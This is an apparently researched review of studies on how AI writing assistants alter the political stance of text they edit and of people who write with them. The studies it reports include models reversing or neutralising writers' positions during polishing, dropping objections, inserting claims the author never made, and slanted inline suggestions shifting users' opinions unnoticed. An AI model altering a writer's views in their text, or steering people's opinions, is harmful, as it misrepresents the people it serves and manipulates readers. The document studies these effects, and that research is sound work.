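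Other judges have done better. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) measured how the wording of political questions changes models' answers. It used the median score of three judge models and checked it against the scores of three people on 200 answers. The correlation between the judges' median and the people's median was 0.85, and the two medians fell on the same side of neutral, or both on neutral, for 80.5% of the answers. The average correlation between two individual people was slightly lower, at 0.77.

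But all 200 answers came from models with downloadable weights. Any two judges agreed on which side an answer took in 70% to 78% of cases for these open models, but in only 40% to 58% for closed models such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. A judge that passes its check on one kind of text may therefore be unreliable on another.

In the same study, average effects depended less on the choice of judge than the share of reversed answers did. Replacing the three-judge median with a single judge changed the average effects by at most 0.33 points on the five-point scale. But for the open models, the share of question pairs in which a change of terminology flipped the answer's side was 7.8% with one judge and 20.5% with another, on identical answers. A slightly harsher or softer judge barely changes an average difference but pushes many borderline texts over a cutoff. A report that an assistant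 "reversed the stance in 12% of drafts" therefore deserves more suspicion than a report of an average shift.

Judges can also infer a political slant from features unrelated to the argument. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, tested five models that are now old. The models' F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false labels, ranged from 0.48 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. They also wrongly associated simple prose with support for marijuana. Human coders rely on party labels when they judge political statements, and *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) argues that models do too. Removing party names before scoring is an easy precaution when the text still makes sense without them.

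### Blind readers and the writers themselves

A letter to a newspaper is meant for readers, so their interpretation matters more than any automatic score. In a blind test, several people rate each version without knowing who or what wrote it, and the researcher compares the average ratings. Röttger and colleagues collected roughly ten readers' ratings per paragraph, enough to average out much of the disagreement between readers. Readers notice irony, implication and emphasis, which automatic measures mostly miss.

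Raters who read only the assisted letter can't know that the resident attached a condition about bus money. It helps to ask them a specific question, such as "Would this writer still support the charge if the money went elsewhere?" Raters also need instructions on how to treat hedges. One of the three raters in the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave noticeably more middling ratings than the other two, probably by treating hedged answers as neutral. If raters treated hedges this way, a change in the writer's confidence would look like a change in the strength of the position.

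Writers know things that readers don't, such as whether they chose "probably" deliberately or wrote it out of habit. Their ratings are easy to collect, but writers accept a lot of text that shifts their stance. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, they left about 77% of the AI paragraphs unedited, despite the added extremity that readers noticed. Asking "Does this reflect your view?" encourages writers to say yes. It is better to have them place the finished text on the same 0-to-100 scale they used for their own view beforehand, without showing them their earlier answer. The researcher can then calculate the difference between the two ratings.

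### Separating polish from stance

Before using any of these measures to score letters, researchers should check that it can tell rewrites that reverse a stance from rewrites that keep it. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) starts from 239 policy statements used on voting advice sites and adds controlled rewrites of both kinds. Some reverse the statement with a minimal edit, while others only rearrange the grammar, as in "It is drivers who should pay" for "Drivers should pay".

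AI rewriting changes style and stance at the same time, a problem that pairs like these won't expose. *CLEAR* (2025), which looked most closely at arguments rewritten by Llama 3.1, found that the rewrites had longer words, shorter sentences and lower reading ease, but were also more coherent and persuasive. A classifier that has learned to associate plain prose with one side may report a change of side when only the vocabulary has changed. Human readers can make a similar mistake, because fluent writing tends to sound confident. Some of the extra confidence that readers saw in AI-assisted paragraphs may come from polish, even where the assistant kept every hedge.

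Human labels on matched texts can show how much of a measured stance shift comes from style. Suppose an editor polishes 200 drafts, with instructions to leave every claim, hedge and condition alone. Other people then use a written guide to compare each draft with its polished version, and discard pairs that differ in side, strength, confidence or reservations. Any stance shift a classifier reports in the remaining pairs is an error caused by style. If that error is +0.04 for supporters and −0.04 for opponents, an apparent amplification of 0.10 in the AI rewrites falls to about 0.06, assuming the AI and the editor polished to a similar degree.

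Readers who don't know which version was polished should score the same pairs. If they also see more confidence in the polished versions, that is harder to dismiss as an error, because a councillor reading the letter will get the same impression. It would also mean that the developer can't fully remove the effect by restoring deleted hedges.

### Showing that a shift is small

A non-significant result means only that a study failed to detect a shift in stance, and the easiest way to get one is to use few drafts and noisy scores. Suppose a company tests its assistant on 20 drafts and finds an average shift of +5 on a 0-to-100 scale, with a standard deviation of 20 across drafts. The standard error is 20/√20, or about 4.5, and the p-value is about 0.28, so the company announces that its assistant has no significant effect on stance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +14, so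 the data are compatible with no shift and also with a large one.

Liu and colleagues counted a position as indistinguishable from perfectly preserved if the confidence interval for its success rate reached 1, after widening the intervals to allow for the large number of comparisons. A pass would show very little, because a wider interval reaches 1 more easily. But they used the test to demonstrate failure, which is fair. In 37 of 45 combinations of model and position, fewer than 65% of propositions passed even this lenient test.

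In equivalence testing, the researcher first chooses a margin, the largest average shift in stance that would be too small to matter, before seeing the results. The test starts from the assumption that the true shift lies outside this margin. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to rule out upward and downward shifts beyond the margin. The assistant passes only if both tests reject the starting assumption, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely inside the margin.

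With a margin of ±2 points, a standard deviation of 20 and an observed average shift of exactly zero, the requirement is

1.645 × 20/√n ≤ 2

This gives √n ≥ 16.45, so the test needs about 271 drafts. That is a minimum, because it assumes an observed average of exactly zero, which even an assistant with no true shift will rarely produce. For an 80% chance of passing, an assistant with no true shift needs about 860 drafts, and one with a true shift of 1 point, which is still inside the margin, needs about 2,500. The company's 20 drafts could not have shown equivalence, whatever their average, unless the scores had been far less noisy.

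An assistant can pass on average and still misrepresent individual writers. If the shifts follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 20, about 62% of drafts have a measured shift of more than 10 points. Some of this is scoring noise, which researchers can estimate by having fresh readers score the same unaltered drafts again. Any excess over that noise level is real misrepresentation.

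### Designing the test set

The core of a test set is matched drafts from both sides of each question. People who hold the views should write the drafts without AI, after rating their own stance and making some notes. Researchers then match supporters' and opponents' drafts on strength, length and amount of hedging. Unmatched drafts can make an assistant appear to favor one side when it doesn't, because on a 100-point scale a draft at 95 can rise by at most 5 points, while one at 40 can rise by 60. Each side needs its own equivalence test, because if the assistant made both sides' drafts more extreme, the opposite shifts would cancel out in a pooled test.

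Undecided drafts need a separate group that includes writers who are torn, writers who are indifferent, and writers who want to see a policy trialled before deciding. For these drafts, scorers should check whether the assisted text takes a side and whether it keeps the writer's own reasons. Some drafts should also include a personal detail that suggests the opposite of the writer's view, such as a driver who supports a charge on driving, to catch a model that guesses views from the writer's apparent identity.

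One topic isn't enough, because a model may shift drafts toward one side on gun control but not on parking. Twelve topics with 72 drafts on each side would supply 864 per side, about the number calculated above. That calculation treats drafts as independent, but drafts on the same topic tend to shift together. If the shifts vary a lot between topics, adding topics will help more than adding drafts per topic. Wording each proposition both ways, as "The town should charge drivers" and "Entry to the centre should stay free", also helps. Liu and colleagues noticed that reversals often occurred with negated propositions and with words like "ban", so with only one wording, a model that handles negation badly could appear to have a political preference.

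The last part is a human comparison, in which a person edits the same drafts under the same instruction and the same blind readers score the results. Abdulhai and colleagues compared model edits with the students' own revisions, which are a good guide to what writers do with feedback. But writers may change their minds while revising, so an editor with no stake in the question is a stricter comparison. If the instruction is "make this more forceful" and the editor's versions come out 6 points stronger, the first 6 points of the assistant's shift are what the writer asked for.

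## Tests of models rewriting finished text

Two experiments published in 2026 come close to the design just described. Tsirtsis and colleagues had models edit texts from both sides of contested questions, which makes redirection detectable, but they didn't compare the models with human editors. Abdulhai and colleagues compared models with people revising the same essays, but didn't score which side the revised essays took or how strongly.

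### Editing posts from both sides

Tsirtsis and colleagues used two collections of text that people had already labelled by stance. One contains single-sentence arguments from the web on eight topics, including gun control, the death penalty and nuclear energy. The other contains Twitter posts on six topics, including feminism, atheism and Hillary Clinton. Abortion appears in both, so there are 13 topics. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna and eight models with downloadable weights from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. The models turned the arguments into posts and improved the existing posts. The main results come from improving existing posts, which is closer to the resident's request to tidy up a letter.

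A system prompt told the models to make posts clear and concise while keeping the user's voice and meaning. The request came in three versions, which asked for an improved, more engaging or more polished post. Each model answered every version five times, producing 15 rewrites of each original post. The test didn't measure preservation alone, because asking for a more engaging post invites a change of tone. The system prompt also asked for two or three sentences, so models often had to add something to a one-sentence tweet.

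For each topic, the researchers drew up to 200 posts from each side and scored the posts and their rewrites with the five embedding classifiers described earlier. They then fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for repeated measurements of the same item:

shift = α + γ · (original side) + post effect + request effect + noise

Here α is the average shift over all posts. If the regression codes supporters as +½ and opponents as −½, then α equals D, the measure of redirection, and γ equals 2A. The post effect stops the 15 rewrites of one tweet from counting as 15 independent pieces of evidence. The published results are mostly about α, so they provide much more evidence about redirection than about amplification.

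Gemma 3 12B, the model the researchers analysed in most detail, shifted the stance of the Twitter posts on all six topics, and the 95% credible interval for α excluded zero each time. Posts moved toward "in favour" on abortion, feminism, Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and acknowledging climate change, and toward "against" on atheism. The other models showed mostly the same pattern in both tasks, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no clear shift.

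The published examples suggest that these shifts happen because models replace mockery with something upbeat. One tweet asked whether the country was "so desperate" that it would consider a woman over 60 as president. Qwen3-32B turned it into a tribute to experience and resilience, and the score rose from 0.035 to 0.985. Another tweet mocked alarm about ice cracking in summer, with the hashtag #climatechangehoax. Ministral 3 8B took the alarm literally and changed the hashtag to #ClimateAction. A left-wing lean would also explain some of the shifts, but not the one toward Trump.

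This could also explain the shift on atheism, where the examples of mockery come from atheists. "Jesus is not dead , he wasn't real" became a respectful post about how the story of Jesus continues to inspire people. If critics of a cause tend to be sarcastic and its supporters earnest, a model that removes sarcasm will help the cause. Tsirtsis and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate the shifts and didn't test this explanation, though it would be easy to test by matching supporters' and opponents' posts on sarcasm.

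The researchers also asked models to write their own statement on each topic, starting with "I believe that", and scored these statements in the same way. Models that expressed a more favourable opinion tended to push posts further in favour, with a correlation of 0.41. Squaring this gives 0.17, so a model's stated opinion accounts for about a sixth of the variation in its shifts. This estimate is uncertain because the five models behaved so similarly that the 30 combinations of model and topic are closer to six independent observations. Atheism did not fit this pattern, because the models expressed favourable opinions of it but still tended to edit posts against it. A model's stated opinion is therefore a poor predictor of how it will change someone else's text.

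### Rewrites that changed sides

The main results leave out rewrites that changed sides, which removes the largest errors. Suppose a model rewrites 100 posts that oppose a policy, each with a score of 0.2. If 60 of the rewrites score 0.8 and 40 score 0.3, the average shift is +0.40. Without the 60 reversed posts, it is +0.10.

Tsirtsis and colleagues list the reversals separately. This table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed sides for Gemma 3 12B and GPT-5.6 Luna. The first six rows are improved tweets, and the last two are posts the models drafted from one-sentence arguments.

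| Topic | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against | Luna: against → in favour | Luna: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Abortion | 16.6 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Donald Trump | 7.7 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
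| Gun control | 31.6 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| Death penalty | 0.3 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |

Most reversals go in the same direction as the average shift, so leaving them out makes the main estimates of redirection too small but doesn't change the conclusions. Luna reversed far fewer tweets than Gemma, and its reversals on atheism went slightly the other way, which suggests the atheism result may not apply to stronger models. But on gun control and the death penalty, Luna still reversed many arguments on one side and very few on the other.

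The assumption that people would refuse to post a text that reversed their stance is plausible but untested here. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, writers left most AI paragraphs unedited, but nobody has reported how many of those paragraphs argued against the writer's position.

Some of the reversals are probably better described as neutralisations, which erase the writer's stance without arguing the opposite. Gemma's respectful post about Jesus, for example, erases the writer's stance but adds "Whether you believe in his divinity or not", which takes no position on whether God exists. The classifiers gave the post 0.108, firmly against atheism, because they have no category for neutral texts and it resembles what religious people write.

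The researchers sampled only posts that the classifiers had placed on the correct side, which excluded the posts that are hardest to interpret, including nearly one in five of those about feminism. If the excluded posts are the sarcastic or indirect ones, models may misread them too, and the true reversal rate could be higher than the table shows.

The other effect comes from noise in the scores. Selecting posts with a correct score favours those whose scoring errors pushed them towards the correct side. The rewrites are scored afresh without this advantage, so even perfectly faithful ones would score slightly closer to the middle on average, and a few would appear to change sides. If the classifiers are equally accurate for supporters and opponents, this effect looks like neutralisation and cancels out in D. It can't explain why 61% of one side's posts on feminism changed sides and 0.4%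 of the other's did.

A more serious possibility is that the classifiers misclassify AI polish as support. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the classifiers on an unfamiliar kind of text by using reference texts from one collection to classify abortion texts from the other. Accuracy was 84.4% on tweets and 83.2% on web arguments, close to the usual level. But people wrote both collections, so the test doesn't cover the style of an AI rewrite. A few hundred human ratings of the rewrites would have helped a lot, and they name human participants as a next step.

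One check on AI text added a political viewpoint to Gemma 3 12B's system prompt, in seven steps from "You strongly support conservative views" to "You strongly support liberal views", with nothing added in the middle step. As the prompt became more liberal, the shift toward Clinton grew and the shift toward Trump fell. With strongly conservative prompts, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed. The classifiers therefore respond to real political changes in AI text. However, the check doesn't establish that a score difference of zero means no change in stance, and polishing the text could make that untrue. The check also reveals a practical risk, because one extra sentence that users wouldn't normally see changed how the model edited their opinions, even though the prompt still included an instruction to keep the user's meaning.

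### Revising student essays

Abdulhai and colleagues used essays written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. In the style of an opinion piece for a local newspaper, 86 university students each argued for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the main comparison, the models also received the expert's comments, as the students had.

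The models received five kinds of request: general revision, minimal edits, grammar, completing the essay, and expanding on its ideas. The last two require new material, so large changes are expected. The others are better tests of whether a model leaves an argument unchanged.

To measure the changes, the researchers turned every draft into an embedding vector and used principal component analysis to reduce the vectors to two coordinates while keeping as much of the variation between essays as possible. On the resulting map, an arrow runs from each first draft to its revision. The students' arrows are short and point in many directions. For general revision, the models' arrows are long and nearly parallel, and end in an area that contains no human essays.

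Word choice also changed a lot. The researchers compared word frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their word frequencies differ more. Students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude's general revisions, which changed the essays' meaning least by the embedding measure, averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's exceeded 0.7.

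The prompt for "minimal" edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." That is a request for a full rewrite, so this condition doesn't test what models do when someone asks for as few changes as possible. With the expert's comments, the three models in this condition had average divergences of 0.57 to 0.62 and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", is closer to a real request for light editing, and the changes were much smaller. On the MiniLM embedding model, the shifts under the "minimal" prompt were about five to nine times those under the grammar prompt. On another embedding model, the average shift under the grammar prompt without the expert's comments was between 0.010 and 0.013 for the three models. With the comments, it was about three times as large, at 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. A larger shift is expected,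 because many of the comments given alongside the grammar instruction were about claims and evidence. The finding that even grammar edits change the meaning therefore applies mainly to models that also had advice about the content.

The main comparison supplied the expert's comments with every request, so Claude probably had them when it made the grammar edit described earlier, which swapped the perks and the cons. The comments may explain why Claude also added a point about production costs that the student hadn't made, but they don't excuse the swap.

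A general revision by GPT-5 mini changed a conclusion in a different way. The student had listed several arguments against self-driving cars, including the learning curve and lost profits in other industries, and had said that both sides "make valid points" before concluding that the benefits were greater. GPT-5 mini dropped nearly all of these objections. The only drawbacks it mentioned were that the technology was imperfect and needed development and regulation. It also called continued investment and deployment "the responsible course", though the student hadn't recommended a policy.

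In a third example, a student described with some excitement how Google's cars were already being tested, and Gemini added that their widespread use "presents a complex dual potential". Gemini neutralised this student's enthusiasm, whereas GPT-5 mini had amplified its writer's view. Abdulhai and colleagues argue that the revisions shift essays toward support for self-driving cars, but they base this on reading examples like these rather than on stance scores for all 86 essays.

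The parallel arrows don't show whether stances changed either. A model that made every essay more formal would produce parallel arrows without changing anyone's stance. A model that turned opponents into supporters could also produce them, if "more favourable" happened to lie in that direction on the map. The axes have no labels, so the arrows' direction doesn't show which of these happened. Amplification would push supporters' and opponents' essays apart, but a two-dimensional map might not show this movement if it were small compared with the change in style.

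In general revisions, the models used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. This looks more like emphatic writing than a consistent move toward one side. To check, someone would need to score each essay's stance before and after revision and average the shifts separately for supporters and opponents. This shouldn't be hard, since the essays and code are public.

The comparison with human revisions is also limited, because students revising an assigned essay may do as little as they can get away with. A revision that changes the essay more than theirs did isn't necessarily worse, since a good editor following the expert's advice might also have changed more than the students did.

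### Asking for the writer's voice

*Voice Under Revision* tested asking the model to keep the author's voice, a remedy many people would try first. The study used 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, from sources such as Reddit and oral-history transcripts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts. One asked the model only to rewrite the story, one to improve it while keeping its meaning, and one to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

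The study measured 13 features of style, such as contractions, word length and first-person pronouns. It expressed each change as Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation, where 0.8 counts as large. The average size was 1.11 for "improve" and 1.16 for "rewrite", so the word "improve" doesn't explain the changes. Asking for the author's voice reduced the average to 0.76, a drop of 32%, and 85% of the changes kept the same direction. GPT-5.4 changed the stories least, with an average of 0.60 that fell to 0.37 when the prompt mentioned voice. Gemini changed them most, at 1.45 and 0.97.

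The instruction to keep the writer's voice worked better on what the models added than on what they removed. It cut the increases in emotional words and word length by about 55%, but the losses of first-person pronouns and small grammatical words by only 10% to 15%. The models also still deleted words such as "because" and "therefore". If opinion letters follow the same pattern, the instruction would stop an assistant from inserting "we must act now" more reliably than from deleting "I think" and "probably". Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the study didn't measure anyone's position on a question.

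Even when told to preserve the writer's voice, models sometimes invented a new personality for the narrator. One narrator described messaging a stranger who seemed upset and feeling "the purest form of happiness" afterwards. Claude wrote "Something inside me shifted" and described a quiet happiness that settled softly. The events are the same, but the narrator now seems more literary and more reserved.

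### Similar content in a more uniform style

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied the same problem across groups of writers. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. Across these and their other collections, 87% of the rewrites had an embedding similarity to the original above 0.95, and the researchers concluded that the core content survived.

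The texts also became more alike in complexity. For Reddit stories that Llama 3 rephrased, the variance of a complexity score fell by half, from 0.0091 to 0.0045. Most other combinations showed smaller falls, but the variance rose slightly, though not significantly, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of research abstracts.

Sourati and colleagues studied about 780,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and research abstracts from 2018 onwards. In all three groups, the texts varied less in complexity after ChatGPT's release. In the stories and abstracts, a rise in the share of AI-written texts also predicted later declines in this variation. These are correlations over time, so other changes could have contributed, but they fit the results of the rewriting experiment.

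In a further test, the researchers trained classifiers to guess facts about authors from their original texts, then applied them to AI rewrites. The score for guessing party affiliation fell from 0.664 to 0.591, where random guessing would give 0.490. The classifiers labelled rewritten texts as the work of Democrats more often, even when the author was a Republican. A rewrite can therefore change which party a text seems to come from, at least to software. This isn't necessarily redirection, because a Republican can argue for the same tax cut in prose that a classifier associates with Democrats.

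### How the results fit together

Abdulhai and colleagues used the embedding model MiniLM and concluded that models alter meaning when they rewrite text. *Voice Under Revision* used the same embedding model, found similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between stories and their rewrites, and concluded that the meaning survived. The two studies differ mainly in what they compared the rewrites with. Two unrelated stories have a similarity of about 0.22, so a rewrite is very close to its original by that standard. But a full rewrite changes a text much more than the small edits students make to their own essays. Neither comparison isolates stance. Sentences with opposite meanings can score above 0.95, so models could have reversed many opinions even where Sourati and colleagues found high similarities.

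In all four studies, models kept the subject and shifted the style in a common direction. In an opinion text, style carries part of the stance. "I think we should probably" contains a pronoun, a hedge and an informal tone, all of which polishing tends to remove. Sarcasm is a more extreme case, because the literal meaning is the opposite of the intended one, and a model that tidies the words can easily end up defending the position the writer was mocking. A model could therefore change the opinions expressed in texts without favouring one side, by making every writer sound earnest and assured.

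The party-affiliation result supports a less worrying reading of the evidence for redirection. If classifiers trained on human text label more writers as Democrats after polishing, the classifiers that Tsirtsis and colleagues used may label more writers as feminists for the same reason. This could explain some of the measured shift, but probably not all of it. A bias toward Democrats wouldn't produce a shift toward Trump, and some reversals are visible without a classifier, as when Llama 3.1 8B replaced #AbortionIsMurder with #ProChoice in a tweet. The direction of the shifts on feminism and climate change therefore seems fairly secure, but their exact size is uncertain.

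The reversal rate may also have changed since the test. The rates of the two models whose reversals appear in the table differ by a factor of three on feminism, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the newer and better of them, is no longer OpenAI's latest. The 61% rate therefore may not hold for today's assistants. But better models don't necessarily eliminate the problem, since Luna still turned about a fifth of the arguments against gun control into posts that favoured it.

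For the resident with the letter about the rush-hour charge, the request matters as much as the model. Asking only for grammar corrections, without passing on anyone's comments about the content, produced by far the smallest changes. Asking for an "improved" letter in the resident's own voice would probably add less drama but still remove some of the caution. Even for a light edit, the safest check is to read the list of changes.

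## Experiments with people who write with inline suggestions or a chat assistant

Experiments with more than 4,000 people suggest that people who write with an assistant only partly protect their own stance, and often don't notice when they fail to. They can ignore a suggestion, delete it later or argue with it, whereas in the rewriting tests the model's output was the final result.

### An assistant with a fixed opinion

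Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit post on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant that argued for social media and 491 to write with one that argued against it.

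The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. About a second and a half after the writer paused, a suggestion of at least two sentences began to appear in grey at the cursor, letter by letter. Writers could accept it one word at a time, ask for another or keep typing.

To keep the assistant on one side, the researchers placed a hidden instruction before the writer's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. This worked until a writer argued strongly for the other side, when the model switched to the writer's side. The researchers then added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, which brought the model back to its assigned side. With only the first instruction, this model tended to follow a view that the writer had made clear, and the experiment depended on overriding that tendency. Even with both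 instructions, the writer's words influenced its suggestions. Judges found that 86% of the complete sentences it suggested supported the assigned side, but only 62% of its suggestions did so when it was finishing a sentence the writer had begun.

The same 500 judges labelled the 9,223 sentences in the finished posts. People who wrote alone were slightly critical of social media, with 28% of their sentences arguing that it is good for society and 38% that it is bad. Writers with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely to argue that it is good, and writers with the critical assistant were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they probably compare odds, not percentages. If so, they correspond to increases from 28% to about 44% and from 38% to about 55%.

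On a scale from −1 (bad) to +1 (good), each assistant moved the average post about 0.29, or half a standard deviation, toward its own side. This is a clear case of redirection, because the shifts were equal and opposite and depended only on which assistant people happened to get. The experiment didn't measure how far any one writer moved. The researchers chose not to ask for opinions beforehand because they worried that people who had just stated a view would feel bound to stick to it.

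Haste played a part in the shift. Participants were paid for a task of about six minutes, and some may have accepted suggestions just to finish. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But 0.20 is still a sizeable effect, and people chose their own pace, so the slower writers may also have cared more about the subject. Most participants did not leave the writing to the model. They wrote 63% of their sentences with no help and accepted only 11.5% in full, with the rest a mixture. About a quarter of them accepted nothing, while one in ten took more than three-quarters of the post from the model.

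### Whether the writers changed their minds

A letter should follow a real change of mind, so it matters whether the assistant moved only the posts or also the people.

Jakesch and colleagues surveyed all participants after the writing task, and separated the main question slightly from the task to make its purpose less obvious. Of the people who had written alone, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, each toward the view it promoted.

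The posts therefore moved by about 0.5 standard deviations and the attitudes by about 0.2. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show how much of the change in the posts the writers disagreed with, because a single survey question is a noisier measure than a whole post, and noise shrinks an effect measured in standard deviations. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many posts were closer to the assistant's position than their writers were.

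At the end, the survey also asked people what they had thought before taking part. The assistant affected these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation. The effect is small, but it makes asking writers afterwards what they used to think a less reliable way to establish a baseline.

Only 10% of writers noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with them, compared with 30% when it disagreed. Even when it disagreed, more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Writers were also less likely to notice an effect on themselves when the assistant disagreed with them. About 20% of those writers said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with 34% of those it agreed with. Some of that difference may reflect a real difference in influence, since people accepted more text from an assistant that shared their view.

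Participants could have shifted their answers to please the researchers, but only about 14% guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions.

It is harder to establish how the assistant changed people's minds. It might have supplied arguments they hadn't considered, or they might have deferred to it as an expert. People may also form attitudes partly by observing their own behaviour, so that someone who has just written three sentences against social media concludes that they must be against it. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that arguments are the whole explanation, because the posts leaned toward the assistant's view from the first sentence instead of drifting there gradually. This is weak evidence, since a post leans as soon as its writer accepts a slanted sentence, whether or not the sentence has persuaded them, and the researchers measured attitudes only once, at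 the end.

### Reading an argument or writing with it

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. The topics were more contentious than social media. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, they included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for felons. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant completed the sentence by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

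Attitudes again moved toward the assistant's side. Science News reports a shift of almost half a point on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). Without knowing how widely the answers varied, we can't tell whether this effect is larger than the fifth of a standard deviation in the social media experiment. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the influence was consistent across topics and participants' political leanings. This partly addresses the worry that the earlier result depended on its topic, social media, which the researchers chose because few people hold entrenched views on it.

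The most informative comparison was between the assistant and the same suggestions shown as static text. The static text persuaded people less, though it should have worked equally well if the assistant persuades only by supplying arguments. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant's influence comes partly from leading people to include the slanted views in their own writing. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concluded more cautiously that the information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain the influence. The cautious conclusion seems safer, because inline suggestions also differ from static text in that they keep coming, appear exactly where the writer is looking and fit the sentence in progress.

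The writing explanation also has to account for a Science News report that some of the people who moved toward the assistant's position had accepted none of its suggestions. They can't have persuaded themselves by adopting its sentences, though they may have adopted its ideas.

Warning participants about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". A disclaimer like ChatGPT's, which says that it can make mistakes, also failed to protect people. Experiments of this size could have missed a small benefit from warnings, but they should have detected a large one.

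One plausible reason is that a warning about bias doesn't tell the writer what to do about it. The sentence about cruel and unusual punishment is a standard argument, and a writer checking it for errors would find nothing obviously wrong. The bias lies in the arguments the assistant leaves out, and a writer who has been told to be careful still doesn't see those. The same would be true for a resident whose assistant kept suggesting sentences about shopkeepers and never one about the air on Mill Street.

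### From a suggestion to the writer's own words

Bhat and colleagues tried to find out how suggestions become part of a writer's thinking. They gave 19 people a slanted assistant and the social media question, then interviewed them immediately afterwards. The interviewer replayed each session, pausing whenever a suggestion appeared or the writer accepted or rejected one, and asked what the person had been thinking. Replays help people remember, but people may still invent a plausible reason afterwards. The researchers also analysed 1,291 of the 1,506 logged sessions that Jakesch and colleagues had already published, so this analysis adds detail to that experiment but doesn't replicate it.

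The process they describe begins when writers pause to think and the software, triggered by the pause, interrupts them with suggested text. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," complained one participant, a trained writer, who began typing fast enough to prevent the interruptions.

In the logged sessions, people with an assistant took on average about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for 109 to 112 seconds. The researchers calculated that the same software would have shown suggestions for only about 72 seconds during the pauses of people who wrote alone. People with an assistant presumably spent the other 40 seconds or so reading and judging suggestions, and probably some of the first 72 as well.

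Bhat and colleagues argue that once a suggestion appears, writers stop asking "What do I think about this?" and instead ask "Do I agree with this suggestion?", which is much easier to answer. Many participants had low standards for accepting suggestions. One accepted sentences because they "just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say". Polished prose lowered these standards further, and one person took the vocabulary as a sign that the author had researched the subject. The same participant read each suggestion in full up to about the fourth sentence, then began to accept them without reading to the end.

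This test protects a writer's stance poorly because so many sentences pass it. Someone who supports a rush-hour charge can agree that it might hurt some shops, that enforcement costs money and that the buses need work first, but a letter containing only such sentences would read like an opponent's.

Writers then edited the text they had accepted. Some edits were cosmetic, such as replacing "however" with "but", while others were meant to correct the stance. One participant accepted "overall, social media is good for society" and then deleted "overall" because they were unsure whether the positives outweigh the negatives. Bhat and colleagues regard the result as more qualified, but a reader who sees only "social media is good for society" might well think it less qualified.

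The same person felt that the accepted sentences were generic, then explained from experience how social media connects people. The experience and the words were the writer's own, but they supported a claim that the model had introduced. Psychologists have found that people are more easily persuaded by arguments they develop themselves than by arguments they hear from others, especially when they feel free to choose. Bhat and colleagues suggest that inline suggestions could work this way, but note that their study doesn't establish causes.

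Participants felt free. "I have my free will, I hope," one said, and another pointed to the suggestions they had rejected as evidence that the assistant had not influenced them. Participants controlled which sentences stayed in the text but not which ones the assistant offered.

### Suggested topics in text the writer typed

If writers adopt the assistant's ideas as well as its words, its topics should appear even in sentences they typed themselves. To check this, Bhat and colleagues used language models to sort the suggestions and posts into 20 topics, such as loneliness, global connections and addiction. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in posts written with it.

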